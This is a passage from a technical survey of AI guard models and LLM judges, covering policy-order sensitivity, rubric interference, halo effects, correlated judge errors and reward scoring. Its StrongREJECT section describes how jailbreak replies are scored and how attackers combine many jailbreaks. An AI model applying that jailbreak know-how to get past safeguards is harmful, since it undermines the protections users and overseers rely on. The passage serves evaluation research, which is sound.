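When one prompt contains several policies, their order can affect the answer. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, reversed or shuffled the policies given to text guard models. The accuracy of DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on user-defined policies, fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. The accuracy of GuardReasoner, with 3 billion parameters, rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, but only 66% of its verdicts stayed consistent across orderings. Qwen3-4B, a general model, was consistent in 80% of cases without reasoning and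 89% with it. Reasoning may therefore also make gpt-oss-safeguard somewhat less sensitive to policy order, but Li and colleagues did not test that model.

A model can be built so that order has little effect. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, did this for a video guard model with 8 billion parameters and six harm categories. It processes the policies as follows:

1. The software splits the guidelines into one chunk per policy, with special tokens at the start and end of each.
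2. A mask prevents the tokens of one policy from attending to those of another. They can still attend to the video and the question.
3. Every chunk gets the same position values. A language model normally numbers its input from beginning to end, which places some policies nearer to the question than others. Here they are all equally near.
4. The model writes a description of the video, a yes-or-no flag for each policy and an explanation.

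The second and third steps make the representation of each policy almost independent of its place in the list, though the special tokens still cause small differences. The mask also saves computation because the model doesn't compare every policy with every other. The model still writes its flags in one sequence, so a later flag can depend on an earlier one even when the policies are encoded in parallel.

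Chen and colleagues found evidence of position bias in how much attention each policy received. In InternVL2-8B, the model on which they built SafeWatch, attention had a correlation of −0.90 with position, so earlier policies received more, which is the opposite of what their own explanation of the bias would imply. The bias was nearly as strong in a larger version with 26 billion parameters (−0.82). In SafeWatch, attention had a correlation of only −0.09 with position and 0.73 with the policy that the video violated. InternVL2-8B's correlation with the violated policy was 0.01, but part of this difference may come from training, since InternVL2-8B had not been trained on these policies.

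Attention is only indirect evidence, because the model can pay little attention to a policy and still reach the right verdict on it. The effect on accuracy is more informative. Parallel encoding raised SafeWatch's average accuracy from 65.2% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on new kinds of policy, such as firearms and road accidents, from 77.1% to 82.7%. These results don't separate the effect of removing position bias from that of keeping the policies apart.

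Chen and colleagues also changed the order and wording of the policies together. SafeWatch's accuracy fell to 64.7%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 43.4% to 43.1%. If order has almost no effect on SafeWatch, the new wording must have caused most of the fall. A test that changed only the order would settle this, but Chen and colleagues report no accuracy figures for one.

### Later work on separating policies

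*SafeLens* (2026) describes a newer video guard model, trained on a filtered version of the SafeWatch data and compared with SafeWatch. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for text and images that is the closest successor to SafeWatch's parallel encoding. Its developers found separate checks for each category more reliable than a joint prompt, but too slow for online use. The model therefore processes the content once, then runs all the checks in parallel in a single pass, with a mask that stops the rules from attending to one another. Each check behaves like a separate classifier, so the design avoids interference between the answers as well as between the policies, whereas SafeWatch avoids it only between the policies.

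Others change the training data, not the architecture. Feng and colleagues reorder the rules and change their identifiers, while Li and colleagues never show their model the same list of policies twice. This approach is easier to apply to an existing model, but it only encourages the model to ignore order, whereas a mask with shared positions largely forces it to.

Masks can also cause problems because policies sometimes need to refer to one another. OpenAI's guide recommends stating which policy takes precedence in a conflict, and an exception in one policy may permit what another forbids. If a mask separates the two policies, the model can't take the exception into account when it encodes the rule. A developer using such a mask should therefore put each rule in the same chunk as its exceptions, much as Zhang and colleagues supplied the relevant context with each rule.

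## Rubric judges: all criteria at once or one at a time

Developers who grade replies against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply, also have to decide whether to judge the criteria together or separately. The earlier rubric for a reply to a suicidal user had three criteria: the reply gives no methods, takes the person seriously and points to a helpline. An LLM judge can return all three verdicts in one call or return each in a separate call. A single call costs less and lets the assessment of one criterion inform the others, while separate calls prevent the criteria from influencing each other.

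The usual default is a separate call for each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for rubric grading, works this way because earlier research suggests that judges blur distinct qualities when they assess them together.

### How often verdicts change

An ideal judge's verdict on one criterion doesn't depend on which other criteria are on the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measures how far real judges fall short of this condition. The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on three datasets:

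- HealthBench: 500 medical conversations, with an average of 11.5 yes-or-no criteria written for each one
- ResearchQA: 1,000 scientific questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each, scored from 0 to 4
- FLASK: 1,740 general instructions, with the same three criteria for all, scored from 1 to 5

They used at most ten criteria per conversation and kept a tenth of each dataset for testing. None of the datasets covers harm policies. HealthBench comes closest, because bad medical advice can hurt people, but its judges don't have to recognise harassment or instructions for making weapons.

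The main test compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it in the full list. Another test only changes the order of the list. The share of verdicts that changed, in percent, was:

| Model | HealthBench: alone or together | HealthBench: reordered | ResearchQA: alone or together | ResearchQA: reordered | FLASK: alone or together | FLASK: reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
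| Qwen3-8B | 18.1 | 11.4 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.6 | 11.2 | 23.2 | 20.9 | 27.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.3 | 10.0 | 28.0 | 26.0 | 29.9 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7 | 21.7 | 28.9 | 25.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 |

Reordering the criteria changes nearly as many verdicts as moving from separate to joint judging. A new order adds no information about the reply, so if two orders give different verdicts on a yes-or-no criterion, one of them must be wrong. With 11.2% of verdicts changing, the average error rate over the two orders is at least 5.6%. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations, which also adds no information about the reply, had a similar effect, changing 10.4% of Qwen3-14B's verdicts on HealthBench and 22.7% on ResearchQA.

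On HealthBench, most of the effect of judging criteria together came with the first additional criterion. Qwen3-14B changed 9.9% of its verdicts when it judged two criteria together instead of one at a time, 11.0% with four and 12.6% with eight. On ResearchQA the figures rose more, from 13.3% to 21.3%, and the average change in score roughly doubled. Every criterion is another chance for a change, so the share of HealthBench texts with no changed verdict fell from 80.6% with two criteria to 35.5% with eight. If the changes were independent, the share with eight would have been 34%, so the changes are spread over many texts and not concentrated in a few difficult ones.

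The researchers don't report whether joint judging makes judges stricter or more lenient overall. Their one detailed example shows changes in both directions. Qwen3-14B graded an unsourced answer to a question about business ethics. It gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when judging them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when judging them together.

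Changes that cancel out like this seem to be unusual. For Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA, the total stayed the same for 25% of the answers, but for 23% no individual score had changed, so changes cancelled out exactly in only about 2%. The total changed by 2.1 points on average. It would have changed by about 2.8 if all the changes to an answer had gone in the same direction, and by about 1.5 if each had been equally likely to go up or down. The scores for an answer therefore tend to move together. A general impression of the answer could cause this, but so could a judge that is stricter or more lenient in joint mode.

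The researchers repeated evaluations with different random seeds to rule out chance and found at least 98% agreement. But they used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so changing the seed has almost no effect. A nearly undecided judge could therefore give the same verdict on every run, yet change it after any small edit to the prompt. A control that reworded the prompt without changing the criteria would show how much of the effect comes from the other criteria.

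### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The researchers' remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge to assess each criterion in a list as it would assess that criterion alone. It needs no human labels, because the judge's own behaviour in separate calls serves as the target. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds a few from unrelated conversations.
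2. The model being trained, called the student, writes an analysis and a verdict for every criterion in one answer.
3. The software splits the answer into the analyses and the remaining tokens, which are the verdicts and formatting.
4. A second model, the teacher, processes each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt and computes the probability of every possible next token. The teacher is a slow-moving average of the student's earlier versions.
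5. The student's parameters change so that its probabilities, computed with all the criteria in the prompt, move closer to the teacher's.
6. The teacher's parameters move 0.1% of the way towards the student's.

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t \in A_i} D\big(p_t, q_t^{(i)}\big) + \frac{0.4}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} D'\big(p_t, q_t\big)$$

$A_i$ is the set of tokens in the analysis for criterion $i$, $A$ is the set of tokens in all the analyses, and $S$ is the set of tokens in the verdicts and formatting. The student's probabilities are $p_t$. The teacher's are $q_t^{(i)}$ with one criterion in the prompt and $q_t$ with all of them. $D$ and $D'$ measure the distance between two distributions. The second part of the loss keeps the output in the right format; without it, the student took only tens of steps to lose the ability to write a structured answer. The loss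 never directly pushes a verdict towards the one from a separate call, so the verdicts have to improve through the analyses.

The researchers report how often all the joint verdicts on a text matched the separate ones, before and after training:

| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
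| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

The gains on ResearchQA and FLASK are large. HealthBench has only 50 test conversations, so the gain for Qwen3-14B there amounts to two conversations. After training, reordering changed 8.8% of Qwen3-14B's verdicts on ResearchQA, down from 20.9%. Some of the benefit carried over to new data. Training on ResearchQA alone raised the share of matching verdicts on FLASK from 72.2% to 82.0%.

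Attention patterns fit this result. In ten test examples, attention from Qwen3-14B's analysis of one criterion to its analyses of the others was about 64% lower after training. But ordinary fine-tuning on the separate analyses, joined into one answer, produced about the same consistency on ResearchQA (90.9% of verdicts, against 90.0% for SARA). SARA's advantage is that it changes the judge less. After SARA training, the judge's separate verdicts matched those of the original model in 92.5% of cases, compared with 89.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

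Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge that always answers "met" is perfectly consistent. The SARA paper therefore also compares the HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1, and describes agreement as preserved or improved. In joint mode, agreement rose after training from 79.5% to 80.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 72.6% to 75.5% for Llama, but fell from 77.3% to 73.1% for Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B had agreed with GPT-4.1 less often in separate calls (72.9%) than in joint mode, so SARA may have trained it towards its worse verdicts. The paper acknowledges that other criteria can sometimes provide useful context and that its method can't distinguish this from interference.

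Training also reduces the savings from joint judging. Qwen3-14B's answers on HealthBench grew from 425 to 659 tokens on average because its analyses became more detailed. SARA works less well when the model reasons freely before it answers, since the analyses are then harder for the software to separate. In that mode, the share of ResearchQA texts with no changed verdict rose only from 22% to 29%.

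### Accuracy and cost of the two modes

Human judgements can show whether the changed verdicts are better or worse. In Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the two researchers behind Autorubric test its default with 5,003 human judgements on 1,021 texts. The texts form nine panels (samples from seven public benchmarks) and include chemistry answers, medical replies, learners' essays and chatbot dialogue. Three LLM judges assessed every criterion twice, once in its own call and once with the text's whole rubric:

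| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain from judging together, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differ between the modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differ when the same joint request runs again | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Total cost, separate calls | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
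| Total cost, joint calls | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |

Neither mode is clearly more accurate. In 16 of the 27 combinations of judge and panel, the two modes differ so little that Rao and Callison-Burch count them as equal, and another seven are inconclusive. In the other four, joint judging made Luna and Gemini more accurate on the essays and each less accurate on one other panel. Only the gains on the essays remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

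Those gains look more like the result of a general rise in scores than of better use of the relations between criteria. On the essays, Luna's scores were 1.28 levels too low on average with separate calls and 1.05 too low with joint ones. A general rise helps when most scores are too low, but Luna's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion while rising from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax.

The reruns provide a baseline that the interference study lacks. About half of the differences between the modes would be expected from running the same request again. On the texts with reruns, changing the mode raised the share of changed verdicts above the rerun rate by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. These increases may partly reflect other causes, because the two runs were eight days apart and the providers could have updated their models.

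Judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them all at once, but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini. Cost rose less than the number of requests because a judge writes reasoning for every criterion either way, and some providers charge less for instructions repeated across requests.

#### Decision models

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These were Jev, which also appeared in the comparison of guard models with long policies, and Perplexity's Decider, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each receives all of a text's criteria in one request. Jev judged the whole collection in 29 seconds for about six cents, while the LLM judges cost between 16 and 325 times as much, depending on the judge and the mode.

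Jev and the Decider were often about as accurate as the LLM judges. When the LLM judges assessed each criterion in a separate call, Jev was significantly more accurate than them in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. The results barely changed when the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once. On HealthBench, Jev judged 77.1% of the criteria correctly, the Decider 75.4%, and the LLM judges between 70.4% and 79.6%.

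Jev's probabilities were also fairly well calibrated on the two panels with yes-or-no criteria, where the expected calibration errors were 5.6% and 9.6%. Developers could use such scores in the formulas for joint risk with more confidence than they could use most of the scores described so far. But Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether the questions in one request affect each other's answers. Jev could give a different probability for "points to a helpline" when the same request includes a question about methods, and the accuracy figures wouldn't show the difference.

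### Different judges make the same mistakes

Using separate calls or adding a second judge does not remove errors that all judges share. To measure these, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with graded scales, 84 in total. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that this rate would have been 50.3% if errors were independent, based on how often each judge gives the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct answer. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

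The LLM judges repeated Jev's errors just as often with whole rubrics (96.8%) as with separate calls, so joint judging isn't the cause. Errors in the human labels could partly explain the repeated errors. On the panels with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers. The judges may also lack conventions that the raters knew but the written criteria leave out.

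Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, rule out these explanations by using criteria that a program can check, such as "the reply contains no commas". They looked at criteria that all 12 models in their study had failed. The correct verdict was always "failed", so if the judges' wrong verdicts were unrelated, their agreement should have been no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31 for five judges from different model families, though on only 60 items. On a set of programming tests with 1,850 items, it was 0.15. Judges evidently share some mistakes even when the criteria are objective.

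This limits what a developer can gain by combining judges. The median verdict of the three LLM judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated systems that use Jev's answer when it is confident and send the other cases to one of these judges. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, such a system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. It can still save money, but to improve accuracy it needs a second judge that correctly handles the cases the first gets wrong.

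### The case for judging together

The strongest results in favour of joint judging come from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, who classified texts by the moral values they express. The labels were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Using GPT-4o-mini on a set of 17,886 Reddit comments, they compared three ways of prompting:

- one call for all five labels
- one call per label
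- a prompted version of the classifier chain, with one call per label but with predictions for the other four labels included in the prompt

Asking for all the labels at once raised F1 on every label by 0.03 to 0.25 compared with separate calls. For authority, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43, and for sanctity from 0.14 to 0.38. The chain improved on separate calls by 0.09 to 0.29, about as much as the joint prompt. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from dependence between the labels, since its answers on some values provide context for the others.

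The chain experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The predictions it included came from the joint prompt, the method whose success it was supposed to explain. It also showed the model the names of the other labels. A model asked only whether a comment concerns authority has to decide how broadly to interpret the word. If it also sees "loyalty" and "fairness", it can reserve "authority" for comments that no other label fits better. The names alone, without the predictions, might therefore produce much of the gain.

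The advantage of joint prompts also varies with the task and the model. Ma and colleagues found that a written list had a higher F1 than separate calls on moral values but not on emotions. Zhang and colleagues tested independent rules and found that separate calls helped gpt-oss-safeguard-120b but not GPT-5.5.

A smaller argument for joint judging comes from self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own replies. Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge wrongly passes a criterion that its own reply failed, then divided this by the rate for replies from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the ratio was slightly higher when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all of them. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away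 a failure in its own reply, but they didn't test this.

This result is weak evidence for choosing between the modes. The comparison included only open-weight judges. IFEval also has 834 criteria for 541 prompts, so at least 248 prompts have a single criterion, and for those the judge gets the same question in both modes. A rubric with ten criteria could show a larger difference or none.

### Telling useful correlation from interference

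Other criteria can legitimately help a judge. A judge that has already found a method of suicide in a reply has good reason to look more closely at whether the reply takes the person seriously. A list written for one conversation, as in HealthBench, can also give the judge context. For example, a criterion about calling an ambulance suggests an emergency, which could affect how the judge interprets "gives appropriate advice". Neighbouring criteria can also clarify what each one is meant to cover, as the names of the moral values may have done in *MoVa*.

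Interference also links the verdicts, but the link comes from the judge, not the reply. A judge influenced by a reply's warm tone might mark the helpline criterion as met even though the reply mentions no helpline. Real correlation and interference both make verdicts on the same text more similar, so a high correlation between verdicts doesn't show which one caused it. Using real correlation should make verdicts more accurate, whereas interference makes them depend on something irrelevant.

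Judging criteria together rather than separately can affect the combined verdict even if the accuracy per criterion stays the same. As with two harms in one text, a reply that fails two criteria is more likely to pass if the judge tends to miss both failures at once. Rao and Callison-Burch compare the modes by accuracy per criterion, so the near-tie they found doesn't show whether joint judging makes the judge more likely to miss both.

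Reordering the list and adding unrelated criteria are the cleanest tests for interference. Neither gives the judge any information about the reply, so any systematic change in a verdict is a fault. But a judge could pass both tests and still be biased if it forms a general impression of the reply before looking at the criteria, and that impression skews its verdicts the same way every time.

With human labels, a developer can tell whether a change of mode corrects errors or creates them. On HealthBench, Luna's verdicts differed between the modes on about 48 of 406 criteria, but it judged only two more criteria correctly in joint mode. Switching from separate to joint judging must therefore have corrected roughly 25 verdicts and introduced 23 new errors. A developer can run this comparison on a few hundred labelled examples. They can also use the same data to check whether the judge is wrong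 on two criteria of the same text more often in joint mode than in separate calls.

Extending the chain experiment in *MoVa* could show whether a judge uses the relations between criteria. The judge would assess one criterion at a time, with four versions of the prompt: the other criteria without answers, with correct answers from human raters, with the judge's own earlier answers, and with answers from a random other text. If only the names of the criteria help, the judge should do as well with the first version as with the second. If it also uses the correlations between criteria, the correct answers should make it more accurate. The random answers would test how easily the judge is misled, because a judge that relies on the text should mostly ignore them. None of the studies described here ran all four versions.

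## When one judge's scores are turned into one number

A judge that grades a reply on several criteria often has to supply a single number, because a benchmark needs a total or a training algorithm needs a reward. The simplest way to get one is to average the scores. Errors cancel out poorly in an average when a judge that is too generous on one criterion is also too generous on the others.

### The error of an average

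Suppose a judge gives $m$ scores, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors on any two scores have a correlation of $r$. The error of the average then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big(1+(m-1)r\big)$$

With five scores and a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average is $0.52\,\sigma^2$, whereas independent errors would give $0.20\,\sigma^2$. The five scores therefore carry about as much information as two independent ones (1/0.52 = 1.9). Adding more criteria barely reduces the variance, which is still $0.43\,\sigma^2$ with 20 scores and can never fall below $0.40\,\sigma^2$.

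The formula needs the correlation between errors, which is harder to measure than the correlation between scores. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) gives correlations between scores on five rubric criteria over 210 attempts by AI agents. They range from 0.45 to 0.74 and average about 0.60. The paper infers that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying factors, not five. That may be right, but it would be a mistake to use 0.60 as the correlation between errors, because an agent that does good work may really deserve high scores on all five criteria.

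### Separating halo from real correlation

Halo is the part of the correlation that comes from the rater's general impression. The most thorough measurement of halo in LLM judges is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay grading. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve judges from four providers graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies. The audit also used 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people graded each essay.

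Sunkavalli measures halo as follows:

1. Fit a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates one overall quality for each essay, a severity for each judge and a difficulty for each competency:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_{\text{essay}} - \alpha_{\text{judge}} - \delta_{\text{competency}} - \rho_{\text{run}} - \tau_k$$

2. Subtract the score that the model expects from the actual score, and standardise the difference. This is the residual.
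3. For each judge, compute the correlation between the residuals for every pair of competencies.
4. Average the correlations over the ten pairs.

The left side of the equation is the log odds of grade $k$ against the next lower grade, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of that step. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points on every competency, and the judge gives 160 on all five. All five residuals are positive, and if this happens with many essays, the residuals correlate. A good essay's high scores on everything don't count as halo, because the essay's overall quality already explains them.

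The judges' raw scores on the ENEM essays had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, but their residual halo was only 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.26. If residual halo is the correlation between a judge's errors, the judge's five scores are equivalent to between 1.7 and 3.1 independent scores.

The separation isn't perfect. The model has only one number for an essay's quality, so if two competencies really are more closely correlated than the rest, the extra correlation looks like halo. If all the judges share a wrong impression of an essay, that impression is counted as the essay's quality and the halo goes undetected. This is a realistic worry, because on ELLIPSE, a set of learners' essays, Rao and Callison-Burch found an average weighted kappa of 0.38 among four automated judges but only 0.18 between these judges and the human labels (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

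With a single judge, it is harder to separate a reply's quality from the halo effect, in which the judge's general impression of a reply influences its verdict on each criterion. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that an estimate of each reply's overall quality explains 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of rubric verdicts. If that estimate comes from one judge's verdicts, it includes the judge's general impression, so the high percentages don't show that the halo effect is small.

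### A comparison that reversed

Sunkavalli first compared the judges' halo on the ENEM essays with that of human raters on two ASAP sets. The judges averaged 0.264 and the humans 0.148, a difference just above the 0.10 threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the human average combined results of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set with 0.26 on the other. The judges and the humans had also graded different essays, in different languages and with different rubrics.

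An independent review raised this problem, so Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges grade the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters and fitted one model per set to all the scores. Residual halo was now as follows:

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

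In this comparison, the humans show more halo than most of the judges, and on each set no judge shows more halo than the human with the higher halo value.

The reversal comes mainly from the human figures, which rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, while the judges' figures hardly changed. The human scores were the same as before, but the model was different. When it contains only two human raters, each supplies half the evidence about an essay's overall quality, so much of their general impression probably ends up in the quality estimate. With 11 judges added, that estimate mostly reflects the judges' opinion. A human who thinks more highly of an essay than the judges do then has positive residuals on every trait, which counts as halo even if the human is right.

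So the second comparison doesn't show that LLM judges have less halo than people. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved, and points out that the check might never have happened if the first result had gone the other way. Comparisons of a judge with itself are easier to interpret. For six of the cheaper judges, grading each competency in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, which would make five scores equivalent to about 3.0 independent ones instead of 2.2.

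These results are for essays, and safety judgements may differ. An essay has some degree of every competency, whereas most texts contain none of the harms on a list. A judge's impression that a text "looks dangerous" could also affect its scores more or less than an impression of good writing does. Anyone with several judges' scores for the same texts could run the same analysis on a safety rubric, but there seems to be no such published audit.

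#### Repeated calls and constant errors

Developers sometimes average several calls to the same judge instead, but the audit's figures suggest this helps little. For the total ENEM score, the variance was 4,048 from differences in the judges' severity, 3,471 from their disagreements about particular essays, 1,877 from chance variation between repeated calls, and 245 from severity that varied with the essay topic. Averaging ten calls to one judge reduces only the chance variation, which removes about 18% of the sum of these variances. Averaging one call to each of ten judges would remove 90%, though these figures exclude errors that all the judges share.

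Severity matters most when someone applies a threshold to the total. On a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the most severe averaged 189 below. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays, measured against the reference. Subtracting the judge's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%. The correction also goes out of date when the model changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points. A developer who blocks replies above some total safety score faces the same problem when the judge changes.

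### StrongREJECT: one label that can cancel the others

An average limits the damage from a single wrong score, but a product doesn't. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how much a jailbroken chatbot really helps an attacker, since many "successful" jailbreaks produce nonsense. Their judge reads a forbidden request and the chatbot's reply, then answers three questions: whether the reply refuses (0 or 1), how specific it is and how convincing it is (both from 1 to 5). After rescaling the last two to run from 0 to 1, the score is

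$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Suppose a reply opens with "I can't recommend this" and then gives complete instructions. These are three possible results:

| Judge's answers | Refused | Specific | Convincing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Convincing one step too low | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| Refusal wrongly detected | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |

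A mistake of one step on the five-point scale changes the score by 0.125. Wrongly labelling the reply a refusal lowers the score from 0.875 to 0, even though the judge correctly rated the reply as specific and convincing. GLiGuard's refusal rule carries the same risk. Missing a refusal usually distorts the score less, because the reply only gets points if it is also rated specific or convincing. A polite refusal rated fully convincing but not at all specific would get 0.5.

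Souly and colleagues chose this rule because a chatbot that answers an irrelevant question can score highly on the other two features. Their prompt also counts a reply as a refusal if it has no content relevant to the request, or no specific information that would help the user. Refusal and specificity therefore overlap by definition, and one misreading can affect both. For example, if the judge doesn't recognise coded instructions as useful, it may label the reply both unspecific and a refusal.

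For a single reply, the refusal label can easily be the largest source of error. If the correct score is 0.8 and the judge wrongly labels 5% of replies as refusals, these mistakes add a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.8^2 = 0.030$. If the other two scores each have a standard error of half a step (0.125) and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, their average adds only 0.011. The average over many replies is affected less, falling from 0.80 to 0.76. But if another, equally effective jailbreak makes the chatbot apologise before it complies, and the judge mistakes 20% of those replies for refusals, that jailbreak's average falls to 0.64 and it looks clearly worse.

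#### How accurate the score is

Souly and colleagues compared the score with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Its average absolute error was 0.077, against 0.090 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.580 for a simple search for refusal phrases. The reported errors imply that the raters judged about three quarters of the replies completely harmless, and a score near zero is easy to get right for these. On the remaining replies its average error was 0.196, still the lowest of all the evaluators tested. The raters gave each reply one overall rating, so the comparison can't show how much of the error comes from wrong refusal labels.

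*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and images, gives some idea of how reliable such labels are. It uses LLM judges to assign three yes-or-no labels, including one for refusal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on the refusal label for 92.1% of replies, so their average error rate on it is at least about 4%. Under StrongREJECT's formula, each disagreement would determine whether a reply scores zero or keeps the score from its other ratings.

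Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges for six yes-or-no judgements in one prompt, then repeated this after translating the texts into five languages. On violence and similar topics, the refusal labels were very consistent across languages (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.99), while alpha for "is the response safe?" ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. Refusal therefore seems to be one of the more stable judgements for openly harmful requests. On topics such as financial advice, nearly all the refusal labels matched, but alpha was zero for two of the judges. Almost none of the replies on those topics were refusals, so the matching labels don't show that the judges could recognise one.

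#### The maximum over many jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues also report that if an attacker tries 37 jailbreaks and keeps the best reply to each request, the average score is 0.95 to 0.99 on three chatbots, although no single jailbreak averages more than 0.74. Taking the maximum works like an "any" verdict, so the judge's false alarms accumulate. Harmless replies got an average score of 0.039. If this came from 3.9% of them scoring 1, a request with 37 harmless replies would have a 77% chance of a false score of 1, assuming independent errors. If it came from many very low scores, the maximum would hardly change. The average doesn't show which is the case, so it would be worth having people check the highest-scoring replies.

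StrongREJECT is still in use. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the same formula to models that reason before they answer, and shows the judge only the final reply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the three questions, including the instruction to give the higher score when in doubt.

### ArmoRM: removing a correlation before weighting

StrongREJECT gives its two graded features equal weight for every request. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, corrects its scores for one known correlation, then combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings from eight datasets, including helpfulness, honesty, code readability and one safety rating from BeaverTails. A single linear layer computes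 all 19 predictions from the same internal representation, so their errors are probably correlated.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity, so any weighted average would favour long replies. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that $r_i'$ and $r_{\text{verbose}}$ have a rank correlation of zero on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated replies. The correction uses the model's prediction of how verbose a reply is, not the reply's measured length, so it fails when that prediction is wrong.

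With the ordinary correlation coefficient $\rho_i$ in place of the rank correlation, the multiple would be

$$\lambda_i = \rho_i\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\text{verbose}}}$$

where the $\sigma$ are standard deviations. Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.20, verbosity 0.10, and their correlation is 0.6, so that $\lambda = 1.2$. A reply with 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.60 for verbosity gets an adjusted score of −0.02. A shorter reply with 0.64 and 0.50 gets 0.04 and overtakes it.

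Next, a small network reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i' = \sum_i w_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i w_i\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

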